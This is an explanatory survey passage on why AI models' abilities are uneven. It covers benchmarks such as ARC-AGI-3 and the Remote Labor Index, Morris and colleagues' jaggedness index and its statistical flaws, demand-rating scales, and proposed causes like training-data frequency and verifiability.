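Models do much worse when a question pushes them to start calculating. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, and surrounded them with numbers. A model passed if it pointed out the problem and did not go on to produce a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the twelve models, at 54.8 per cent, and eight scored below 30 per cent. But the researchers selected requests on which a strong model had failed and rewrote many of those it had answered correctly, so these scores don't estimate how often people will meet the problem in ordinary use.

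DeepSeek V4 Pro came first in Li and colleagues' test but passed only 14.4 per cent of the requests in Wu and colleagues' test. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Li and colleagues had the model choose between two actions, which prompts it to compare them. Wu and colleagues had it help with a task, and many models helped even after noticing that the task was impossible. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, went ahead in 86 per cent of the cases in which it had recognised the trap. The models usually got the same facts right when the researchers asked about them without the surrounding task, so these failures are lapses in applying knowledge the models have.

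Opper later polled 35 models in the undated *I Want to Wash My Car*, and 22 still said "walk" while 12 said "drive". The original question is becoming less useful as a test because models can learn the answer from online discussion of it. New questions of the same type would be better evidence. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out after the studies by Li and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, so neither study tested them.

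### Learning an unfamiliar game

People can usually work out a simple new game by playing it. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games with no instructions, to test whether AI systems can do the same. A player has to discover what each control does, guess the aim and achieve it. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and people could solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

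GPT-6 Astra largely closed the gap in September 2026. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored up to 99.9 per cent. At its highest effort setting, it also needed fewer actions than people on 96 per cent of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions even after AI systems could finish the games. The human benchmark was fairly demanding because it was the median for only those players who completed the level. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since scored 100 per cent.

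The games are more orderly than most things people learn, with fixed rules, actions that always have the same result, and a definite end. ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of AGI. But learning a new game from a few tries no longer belongs among the things that most people can do and models can't. OpenAI reports a less artificial example, in which its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial card game released after the model's training data ended.

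Those near-perfect scores depend on how much information the model can keep from one move to the next. ARC Prize tested Astra with two *harnesses* (software that connects a model to a task). The standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other, which used features designed by OpenAI, also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and compressed it when it grew too long. At the highest effort setting, the same model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the one that preserved its reasoning.

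### Remembering and improving over months

The same problem arises on a larger scale when someone works with a model for weeks. *Continual learning* means lasting improvement from experience after training has ended. People do it without trying. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so what it learns in a conversation lasts only while that conversation's text remains in its context, the material it can take into account at once. Many products save notes from earlier conversations and insert them into later ones, but these notes only add information to the context and do not make the model more skilled.

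The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, that models are held back at work mainly by their inability to learn on the job. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools with them for tasks like tidying up transcripts and choosing clips. He rated the models about five out of ten at these tasks, which impressed him, but they didn't get better with practice. In his view, employees are valuable largely because they build up knowledge of the job, examine their own mistakes and find small improvements.

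Patel compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after a single attempt. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play. Nobody would learn the saxophone that way, however good the notes became. Users of a language model can likewise only improve the instructions.

One reply is that a long enough context makes this kind of learning unnecessary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a version of this argument when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. He pointed out that models can take in about a million tokens at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read, and that they learn a good deal from what is in their context. On this view, a model could read the whole history of a job each morning and start work as well informed as a colleague who had been there for months.

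A small experiment with a real car shows how much a model can learn in this way. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler had general-purpose models steer a Toyota Corolla round a course marked with cones, with a person ready to brake. Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous chat, so it could use its earlier attempts. GPT-6 Astra got 49 per cent of the way on its first attempt and finished on its second. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 9, 10 and then 45 per cent. With so few attempts, luck may explain part of the improvement, but Astra's is hard to attribute to luck alone. A person who had learned the course would still know it the next day, whereas the same model in a new chat would have only the information about it that somebody had saved.

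Patel had already objected to relying on saved text. A coding assistant he used would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the software had shortened their session to a summary that left out the reason for the change. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 fit both sides of the argument. It played almost perfectly with a fuller record of its own reasoning, which fits Amodei's reply, but did much worse with only its notes, which fits Patel's complaint. The disagreement is about whether developers can keep enough of the record as a job grows from an hour to a year, and whether a written record could contain everything an experienced worker knows.

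By December 2025 Patel was less absolute. He wrote that he expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and that it would be real progress, but that learning on the job as well as a person does might take another five to ten years. The evidence for this gap is weaker than for the short tasks, because it comes mostly from how the systems work and from the experience of users like Patel, not from a trial in which a model and a new employee do the same job for six months. Even so, this is one of the clearest cases here of a missing ability, because asking a model again does not give it yesterday's experience.

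### Driving and housework

Developers have adapted language models to control robots. The model receives camera images and an instruction, and produces movements instead of text. These robots perform well in controlled settings. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate.

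A kitchen is harder for a robot than a production line, where similar parts arrive in the same place all day. Plates come in different shapes, some have food on them, and households keep them in different places. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested such work in simulation, with 50 long household tasks that involved moving around a house and using two arms. The winning system earned 26 per cent of the available score, including credit for partly finished tasks. People had completed the tasks by steering the same simulated robot by remote control to provide training examples, so the robot's body was capable of them.

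That result is a year old, and robots have probably improved since. But a factory success rate doesn't show that a robot can now tidy an unfamiliar house, which most adults can do without instructions. Until someone measures that directly, housework should count among the abilities that models largely lack, though this is less certain than it is for memory.

The driving experiment suggests how far models still lag behind people in controlling things in real time. Astra's successful run covered about 135 metres in 5 minutes and 22 seconds, an average of 1.5 kilometres an hour, or roughly a third of walking pace. Finishing at all was remarkable for a general-purpose model that was not built to drive, but an ordinary driver would have completed the course in well under a minute.

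### Whole paid projects

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) designed the *Remote Labor Index* to measure whether AI agents can finish work that someone will pay for, rather than answer a single question correctly. They collected projects that freelancers had completed for clients in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than about eleven hours. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and evaluators judge whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

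When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. An agent that matches a professional on about two projects in five clearly has much of the ability it needs, but it would still disappoint a client more often than not.

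Lapses matter more in a long project because one bad step can spoil the result. Suppose a project takes 50 steps, all of which have to go right, and the agent never notices its own mistakes. It would need to get each step right about 93 per cent of the time to finish 2.5 per cent of such projects, and about 98 per cent of the time to finish 41.3 per cent. An agent that is right 98 per cent of the time can therefore still fail at most of its projects. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, and real projects don't divide so neatly, but the example shows how a modest gain in reliability could produce most of a very large rise in finished work.

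This comparison is much stricter than the ones for clocks or car washes. Most adults could not produce an architectural drawing or an animated video that a client would accept, and many would score below 41 per cent on the index. The remaining gap is between AI agents and professionals working in their own fields.

The index also favours the agents in one respect, because each project comes with a written brief and everything needed to complete it. A freelancer on a tenth job for the same client knows without written instructions which colours the client dislikes and which deadlines are firm.

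## How can an uneven profile be measured?

Results on clocks, car washes and freelance projects can't go directly on one chart. People get about 90 per cent on ClockBench, but the Remote Labor Index has no human percentage, because a professional's work is the standard a model has to meet. To draw a capability profile, a researcher has to choose which abilities to include, which people to use as the baseline, and how to put scores from different tests on a common scale. Each choice can change how uneven the same model's profile looks.

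### Which abilities to include

In January 2026, nine researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a method for measuring jaggedness. Their paper, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), describes three frameworks that could supply the list of abilities: cognitive abilities, practical skills and deployed impacts.

Lists of cognitive abilities, such as reasoning, memory and world knowledge, come from psychology. They usually have ten to twenty headings, few enough to fit on one chart, and one proposed definition of AGI uses a list of ten. But psychologists made these lists for people, so the lists may leave out things that only a machine can do. A model that scores high on memory also may not do well at the jobs for which people need a good memory.

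Practical skills, such as writing, mathematics and coding, are easier for users to interpret, and many benchmarks already test them. But there are so many skills that a chart can show only a somewhat arbitrary selection. The US government's O\*NET database has 232 work activities, and the European Commission's ESCO database has about 14,000 skills. The skills that matter also change as jobs and schools change.

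Deployed impacts are the tasks that people actually give to models and the value of those tasks. Policymakers might find this framework especially useful. However, a task's value varies with time and place, and usage data exist only after people start using models for that task.

The framework can determine whether a weakness shows up. Misreading clocks would lower a model's score for visual perception on a list of cognitive abilities, but a list of professional skills might not include it. On a list based on how people actually use chatbots, it would probably carry almost no weight, since few people need a chatbot to read a clock in a photograph.

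Researchers also study some abilities much more than others. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, sorted 15,934 papers on language models from four major conferences into 14 domains of ability. About 22 per cent of the papers dealt directly with the meaning of language and 21 per cent with reasoning, while six domains each appeared in fewer than 2 per cent. In ten of the 14 domains, a single narrower skill appeared in at least 90 per cent of that domain's papers. A profile based on the available tests may therefore have several scores for reasoning and none for a neglected ability.

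### Which people to compare with

Morris and colleagues consider both a representative sample of adults and a sample of experts as human baselines. Data on ordinary adults are often easier to get, but experts are more relevant for judging whether a model could do skilled work or cause serious harm. For example, a model's coding ability matters to cybersecurity mainly in comparison with that of expert programmers.

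*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing a representative sample of adults with the same instructions, tools and answer format as the AI system. The adults should have completed at least upper secondary education because real tasks draw on knowledge that people usually gain through formal education.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that a baseline of the whole population would be easier for AI to reach, since it would include babies and people with age-related cognitive decline. The paper compares choosing the people for a baseline to choosing a unit like the metre or the degree Celsius. Once human data have fixed the scale, researchers can place any group of people or AI system on it. But this works for a profile only if the same people fix the scale for every ability. Otherwise, a difference between two scores may just reflect a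 difference between the groups used to fix the scales.

### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues put different tests on a common scale by comparing the model with people on each one. Suppose a model scores *x* on a task, and the people in the baseline average μ with a standard deviation of σ, which measures how widely their scores vary. The model's *z-score* is

*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ,

the number of human standard deviations by which it is above or below the human average.

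Some z-scores would be enormous, because models can do a few things that people can barely do at all. To stop these from swamping the rest, Morris and colleagues clip every score at a limit *C*:

*z′* = max(−*C*, min(*C*, *z*)).

They use *C* = 3 as an example, so a z-score of 12 counts as 3. (They also mention a measure based on medians, which would be less sensitive to extreme scores.) The *jaggedness index*, *J*, is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across *N* tasks:

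*J* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*z′ᵢ* − *z̄′*)² ],

where *z̄′* is their average. *J* is zero if the model is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task. It can't be higher than *C*.

Their worked example uses two tests. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a 15-question contest for strong school students. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. It belongs to the same series as the games in ARC-AGI-3.

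| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 75% | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's two z-scores average 0.49, and each is about 1.50 away from that average, so *J* is about 1.50. With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the scores. For Gemini 3 Pro, it is (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91. The newer model's average is higher, at 1.38, and its *J* is about 0.6 lower, so it was both more capable and less jagged on these two tests. Morris and colleagues present the numbers to illustrate the method, not to estimate how jagged the models are.

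### Problems with the index

The example compares the model with different people on the two tests. Students have to do well in an earlier contest to enter the AIME, whereas the baseline for ARC-AGI-1 is ordinary adults. Most adults would solve very few AIME problems, so using them as the baseline for both tests would raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score well above 1.99. If it reached the cap of 3, *J* would be (3 + 1.02) / 2, or about 2.0, and the model would look a third more jagged without having changed. The same adjustment raises Gemini 3 Pro's *J* from 0.91 to about 1.27. The newer model is still less jagged, so in this example the baseline affects the size of *J* more than the direction of change between models.

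The tests also limit how far above the human average a model can score. A perfect AIME score is only 2.50 standard deviations above the contest entrants' average, and a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score is 1.57 above the adults' average. So a model that answered every question on both tests correctly would have a *J* of about 0.47, half of Gemini 3 Pro's.

This ceiling explains part of the fall from 1.50 to 0.91. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to full marks in mathematics, so Gemini 3 Pro's z-score there could be at most 0.51 higher. Its z-score for the visual puzzles was 1.49 higher, so *J* would have fallen to about 1.0 even with full marks in mathematics. A harder mathematics test might have shown that the gap between the two abilities had hardly closed.

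On tests that allow higher scores, the cap can hide differences instead. Suppose a model is 4 standard deviations above people on one task and 40 above them on another. Both scores count as 3, so *J* is zero. Once every score has passed the cap, *J* stays at zero, however unequal the raw results are. Raising the cap only delays this, and until then a single extreme score can dominate the index.

*J* also depends on how many tests cover each ability. If Morris and colleagues had added three more mathematics contests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 1.99 on each, its *J* would have dropped from 1.50 to 1.20. This could easily happen by accident, because researchers give some abilities much more attention than others.

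The index is therefore most useful for comparing models on the same tests against the same people, and a value of *J* by itself is not very informative.

### How averaging smooths the human profile

The average person has, by definition, a z-score of zero on every test and so a *J* of zero. Morris and colleagues recognise that real people are uneven too, and use averages for that reason. But this means the index compares one model with a composite of many people, who may be good and bad at different things.

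Suppose human scores on two tests follow a normal curve and are unrelated. A randomly chosen person would then have a *J* of 0.56 on average, and about 20 per cent of people would reach Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists summarise as a general factor. If the correlation between the tests were 0.5, the average *J* would be 0.40 and about 7 per cent of people would reach 0.91. About 3 per cent of people would reach Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.50 if the tests were unrelated, and about 0.3 per cent if the correlation were 0.5.

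These figures are only a rough guide because the models' scores are based on two different groups of people. But they suggest that a newer model's unevenness on a pair of tests may be within the range found among individual people, even though it looks striking beside a flat average.

Averaging also affects a much larger comparison. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on 15 "cognitive functions" under four headings: metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. One metacognition task, for example, measures whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The researchers also gave 153 of the questions to 36 people (12 engineers, 12 PhD students and 12 high-school students).

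The best model scored 66.8 overall on the questions that people answered, just ahead of the engineers' average of 66.7. The median model scored 57.9, below all three human groups. It was furthest behind on self-awareness, where even the lowest-scoring human group was 51 per cent ahead. That lead is less reliable than it sounds, because the human comparison used only two of the four self-awareness functions. On one of these, recognising one's own writing, the researchers fixed the human score at 100 after a pilot test.

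For each function, the researchers also calculated the gap between the highest and lowest scores. This gap averaged 45.27 points for the models and 9.44 points for the human groups. They concluded that human performance is much more stable than the models'.

The design of the comparison could produce this contrast by itself. Each model score comes from a single model, but each human score is the average of 12 people. High and low results tend to cancel out in an average, so averages of 12 people vary only about 29 per cent (1/√12) as much as individuals do. There were also 18 models but only three human groups, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to grow with the number of scores.

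If individual people and individual models varied equally, with normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of *s*, the expected distance between the highest and lowest of 18 models would be 3.64*s*. For three group averages, each of 12 people, it would be 1.69*s* / √12, or 0.49*s*. The models' range would therefore be more than seven times as wide as the human groups' range. In the actual results it was 4.8 times as wide.

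The two ranges are therefore not evidence that people are more alike than models are. They aren't evidence of the opposite either, because the three groups differ in age and education, which pushes their averages apart. A fair comparison would need the scores of the 36 individuals. Even then, it would show how much models differ from one another on the same function, whereas jaggedness is how much one model's scores differ across functions.

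Models can also score like people while making different mistakes. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang et al., 2026) compared 54 open-weight models with human data on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. In one of these, the *n*-back task, participants go through a series of items and respond whenever an item matches the one *n* places earlier. Both people and models wrongly respond more often to "lures", which are non-matching items designed to look like matches, than to other non-matching items. But the models also wrongly responded to those other items far more often than people did. A profile that recorded only the extra errors on lures would make models and people look alike.

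### Rating the demands of each question

A benchmark score depends on both the model's ability and the difficulty of the questions. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026, first released in March 2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues separate the two by rating how much of each ability a question demands.

The researchers use 18 scales. Eleven are for general abilities such as logical reasoning, five are for areas of knowledge, and two are for how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+". As a rule of thumb, one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can answer a question at level *l*, so nearly everyone should manage level 1, one person in ten level 2, and one in 10,000 level 5. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks by following written guidelines, and its ratings agreed well with those of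 five of the researchers on a sample.

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on one scale by plotting how often it succeeds at each level of demand. They use only questions on which no other demand is higher, and fit an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success.

Adding harder questions lowers a model's percentage of correct answers but should leave its ability unchanged. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), the earlier version of the paper, gives an example with Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. The model answered 62 per cent of a set of natural science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. If the set contained 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, the percentage would fall below 40, but the ability would still be 4.3.

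The ratings can also explain results that seem to conflict. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5 per cent on GSM8K and 13.3 per cent on OlymMATH Hard, both of which are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires only levels 2, 1 and 0 of these abilities, respectively, while a typical OlymMATH Hard question requires about level 4 and sometimes 5. The model's mathematical reasoning is therefore better described by the approximate level it can reach than by a yes or no.

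The levels are less reliable for comparing one ability with another. Zhou and colleagues derived the rule of thumb from statistics on education and extended it to the other scales without testing people on the questions. As an illustration, they suggest that the Sally–Anne test may be level 4 for understanding other minds, a level that only one person in 1,000 should reach. In this test, a child hears that Anne moved Sally's marble while Sally was away, and has to work out where Sally will look for it. Most children pass by about the age of five. If other ratings on that scale are as far off, a model's score for understanding other minds will look too high next to its score for mathematics.

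### Predicting success on new questions

If the scales capture what makes a question hard for a model, they should help predict which new questions the model will get right. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program on the ratings and a measure of how easy it is to guess each question's answer. The program estimated the model's chance of answering other questions correctly.

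They scored these predictions with a measure called AUROC. If you pick at random one question the model got right and one it got wrong, AUROC is the probability that the program gave the first a higher chance of success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1. Predicting from the model's average percentage alone also gives 0.5, because every question then gets the same chance.

The average AUROC was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks that were not in the training data, and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. The predicted chances of success were also close to the actual rates, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

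An AUROC of 0.75 means that the program orders three out of four pairs correctly. That is good enough to help a company choose which of several models should handle a question, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular answer will be right.

Predictions for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, worsened most on new benchmarks. Their AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the other models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the battery had too few very hard questions to show where strong models start to fail. The strongest model they tested, OpenAI's o1, answered 84 per cent of the questions correctly. The models of late 2026 are far stronger, so the method will need many more questions at level 5 and above to predict their failures well.

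### A profile for workplace tasks

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) adapts the demand ratings to help employers decide which work to give to AI. It covers six models from Google and OpenAI. Two language models rated 19,535 benchmark questions for the abilities they demand, and the researchers merged abilities that usually occurred together into eight dimensions.

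Most questions demand several abilities at once, so a wrong answer doesn't show which one was lacking. Prunty and colleagues use a Bayesian method. It starts with a rough assumption about how strong each ability is, and revises it in the light of every right and wrong answer. For each ability *k* that a question demands, the method calculates a margin

*m* = *c* − *D*,

where *c* is the model's capability and *D* is the level that the question demands. It then combines the margins of the *K* abilities involved into one number,

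*q* = α − log[ (1/*K*) Σ *e*^(−*m*) ],

and converts *q* into a chance of success, 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*q*)). The constant α is the same for all the models.

This formula gives the weakest ability the most influence. Suppose a question demands level 2 in both general knowledge and keeping track of hidden objects, and a model has a capability of 5.59 in the first and 0.29 in the second. The margins are 3.59 and −1.71. With α set to zero for simplicity, the chance of success is about 26 per cent. If the method simply averaged the margins, it would be 72 per cent. The capabilities in this example are the highest and lowest of the six models' average estimates:

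| Dimension | Questions answered correctly | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (general knowledge) | 59.0% | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 65.2% | 4.08 |
| Language | 58.8% | 4.02 |
| Information integration and control | 58.8% | 3.70 |
| Episodic memory | 56.0% | 3.23 |
| Action planning and simulation | 57.3% | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 56.8% | 1.22 |
| Object permanence (tracking hidden objects) | 45.8% | 0.29 |

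The accuracy percentages are much closer together than the capability estimates. Accuracy on questions involving semantic memory and on those involving action planning differs by less than two points, but the estimated capabilities differ by 3.6 levels. Most of this separation comes from the statistical method, so the profile is only as reliable as the method's assumptions. No question demanded level 5 in any ability, for instance, so the estimate of 5.59 for semantic memory is higher than any level the models were tested on.

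Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated models with known capabilities. It recovered the shape of the models' profiles well, with a correlation of 0.92. But the researchers generated the simulated answers with the same formula that the method assumes, so the test shows only that the method works if real models combine their abilities in that way. Whether they do is still an open question.

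The levels also mean different things for different abilities, and there is no human profile to compare them with. A model that scores 5.59 for semantic memory and 0.29 for object permanence does not necessarily compare better with people on semantic memory than on object permanence. The table therefore can't show how jagged the models are in Morris and colleagues' sense.

Comparisons between models on the same dimension are safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for action planning, while the next-best model scored 2.37. The six models differed much less in knowledge and language, and their profiles had similar overall shapes.

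Prunty and colleagues connected the profiles to jobs by asking 410 employees which abilities mattered most in their main activities. Each employee divided 100 points among five abilities for each activity, and the researchers used the averages to weight the models' capabilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, from building rapport to coding, largely because nearly all of them required planning. The results rank the models for each activity but do not estimate how often any model would succeed.

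All the questions were in text, and the models worked without the tools and saved notes they often have in practice. For example, a program that keeps a list of where things are could make up for much of a model's weakness in object permanence. Prunty and colleagues also propose giving parts of the same test to workers, which would produce profiles of individual people on the same scales as the models, instead of a flat human average.

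## What makes the profile uneven?

Researchers have proposed at least six causes of uneven ability, which lie in the training data, the training method or the design of the model. Several can contribute to the same failure, but they lead to different predictions and require different remedies.

### Common text and rare text

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token. Tasks that appear often in the training text frequently affect the penalty for poor predictions, so training keeps improving the model at them, while tasks that hardly ever appear have almost no effect. A model should therefore do better at common tasks than at rare ones, even when a person would find them equally difficult.

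In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested whether five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, did better on common versions of a task than on rare ones. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common online because people use it to hide spoilers. A shift of 12 is no harder, but hardly anyone uses it. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and fewer than 3 per cent for every other shift. All five models were also better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters, and at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

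The answer's own rarity mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

*P*(output | input) ∝ *P*(input | output) × *P*(output).

*P*(input | output) measures how well a possible answer fits the coded message, and *P*(output) measures how likely that answer is as a piece of text. Only one answer fits the coded message, so *P*(output) would make no difference for a perfect model. A real model is slightly unsure about the fit. Suppose it rates "chanted" as a ten times better fit than "changed", but "changed" is fifty times more likely in the sentence. It will then favour the wrong word by five to one. GPT-4 made this mistake with a sentence about names being "chanted for security reasons".

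These models answered without reasoning first. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an early OpenAI model trained to work through a problem before answering. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions, partly because the tests were too easy for it. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was again clearly better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. Even where o1 was equally accurate on both versions, the rare one could take more reasoning. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost perfectly, but used far more reasoning tokens than it did with first letters.

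Models much newer than o1 now exist, but rare words still cause trouble in some tests. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested how well models that had been through only the first stage of training could judge whether sentences were grammatical. On one type of passive sentence, accuracy fell from 91 per cent with common words to 76 per cent with very rare ones. For some other constructions, accuracy did not fall when it was measured by comparing the probabilities that models gave to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

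Frequency in the training text explains many of the low points in a profile, but not the highest points. No training text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### A model that solves only hard puzzles

It is hard to trace a large language model's failure to a gap in its training data, because nobody can list everything the data contains. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small model on a single puzzle, the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order on a four-by-four grid with one empty square.

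Bhatia wrote each puzzle as a sentence in a language of 17 tokens: the 15 tiles, the empty square and a full stop. The first 16 tokens gave the starting board, the next ones gave the tile to move at each step, and the full stop marked the puzzle as solved. A conventional program solved a million random boards, and the model learned to predict the next token in those solutions.

The trained model solved 99.9 per cent of new random boards of a sliding-tile puzzle. It can't have memorised them, because the puzzle has over ten trillion arrangements. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from being solved, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where the correct output was just a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97 per cent.

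Random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the model had probably never started from one in its million training boards. A child learning the puzzle would solve these easy boards first.

The model had practiced the last move, because every solution it learned from passed through a board one move from the end. But that board always came after a long series of moves from a scrambled start, so the model had never practiced on puzzles that started with an easy board. Its skill at finishing a puzzle did not carry over to the same position in this unfamiliar form.

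Adding easy boards would presumably have fixed Bhatia's model, and a large language model's gaps should be less stark because it learns from far more varied text. But large models can also fall back on what is familiar. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how GPT-5.5 mistook an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game for the arcade game *Breakout* and wasted its moves acting on that theory. GPT-6 Astra has since played these games almost perfectly, so this was not a permanent limit.

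### Why larger models learn rarer tasks

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) inserted invented tasks into ordinary training text at controlled frequencies. In one task, the model had to learn a hidden ordering of 100 tokens and compare two of them. Among models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, the larger ones learned much rarer tasks and could also handle examples they had not trained on.

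In a simplified mathematical version, each task consists of features that a model can learn. A feature's usefulness is

*u* = π × λ,

where π is the task's share of the data and λ is how much the feature helps with that task. A model with room for *N* features ends up with the *N* most useful ones.

Suppose one task makes up 95 per cent of the data and another makes up 5 per cent, and each task's features help by 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by share of the data, the common task's first four features have a usefulness of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's best feature has a usefulness of 0.05. So a model with room for only four features learns nothing about the rare task, but would learn that task's best feature if it had room for a fifth. Doubling the rare task's share to 10 per cent would let the model learn that feature without the extra room. Huang and colleagues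 therefore suggest that adding examples of a task may be more efficient than building a larger model.

Small models also forget the little they learn from each rare example, because updates for common tasks overwrite it before the next one arrives. A larger model has already learned the common tasks well, so those updates are weaker and it retains more of what it learned about the rare task. The experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones, and it is uncertain how well the results extend to them.

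### Practice with automatic checks

Reinforcement learning can take a model well beyond the examples in its training text, but only if something can score its attempts. In his late 2025 essay *Verifiability*, Karpathy argues that this requirement drives the jagged pattern. He says a model can practise a task if it can start over, it can make many attempts, and an automatic process can reward each one.

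Mathematics meets these conditions easily. A program can check a thousand numerical answers in under a second, while an editor spending ten minutes per essay would need about 167 hours to judge a thousand essays. Karpathy therefore expects models to improve quickly at mathematics, code and puzzles, perhaps beyond the best experts, while lagging at creative and strategic work and tasks that need common sense.

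Scores on FrontierMath's hardest problems have risen rapidly, which fits this argument. But it is hard to show that writing has improved less, because subjects without an automatic check usually have no agreed score either. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* draws the same contrast as Karpathy without measuring it. It adds that OpenAI's rumoured "universal verifier", which would extend this kind of training to every subject, had not become a product by the time of GPT-5.4.

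To test directly whether the gains carry over, researchers could take two copies of a model, train only one further on mathematics and code, and compare their essays and advice. Karpathy's essay cites no such experiment. Some indirect evidence suggests that gains carry over between tasks with definite answers. After OpenAI trained o1 to solve reasoning problems, it was much better than earlier models at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word. It seems unlikely that o1 was trained on that task, but OpenAI hasn't published the details of the training.

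For work without definite answers, the best evidence from the earlier comparisons of writing points to a different way of improving models, which is imitation. Expert judges preferred AI text to trained writers' text only after Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned the models on the imitated authors' works. Karpathy calls imitation a weaker method than reinforcement learning, but it was enough to reverse the judges' preference, at least for short excerpts.

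Karpathy has also said that almost everything can be made checkable to some extent, and suggested having a panel of language models judge writing. The panel would need a standard, and because readers disagree about which writing is better, the developer would have to decide whose taste to reward.

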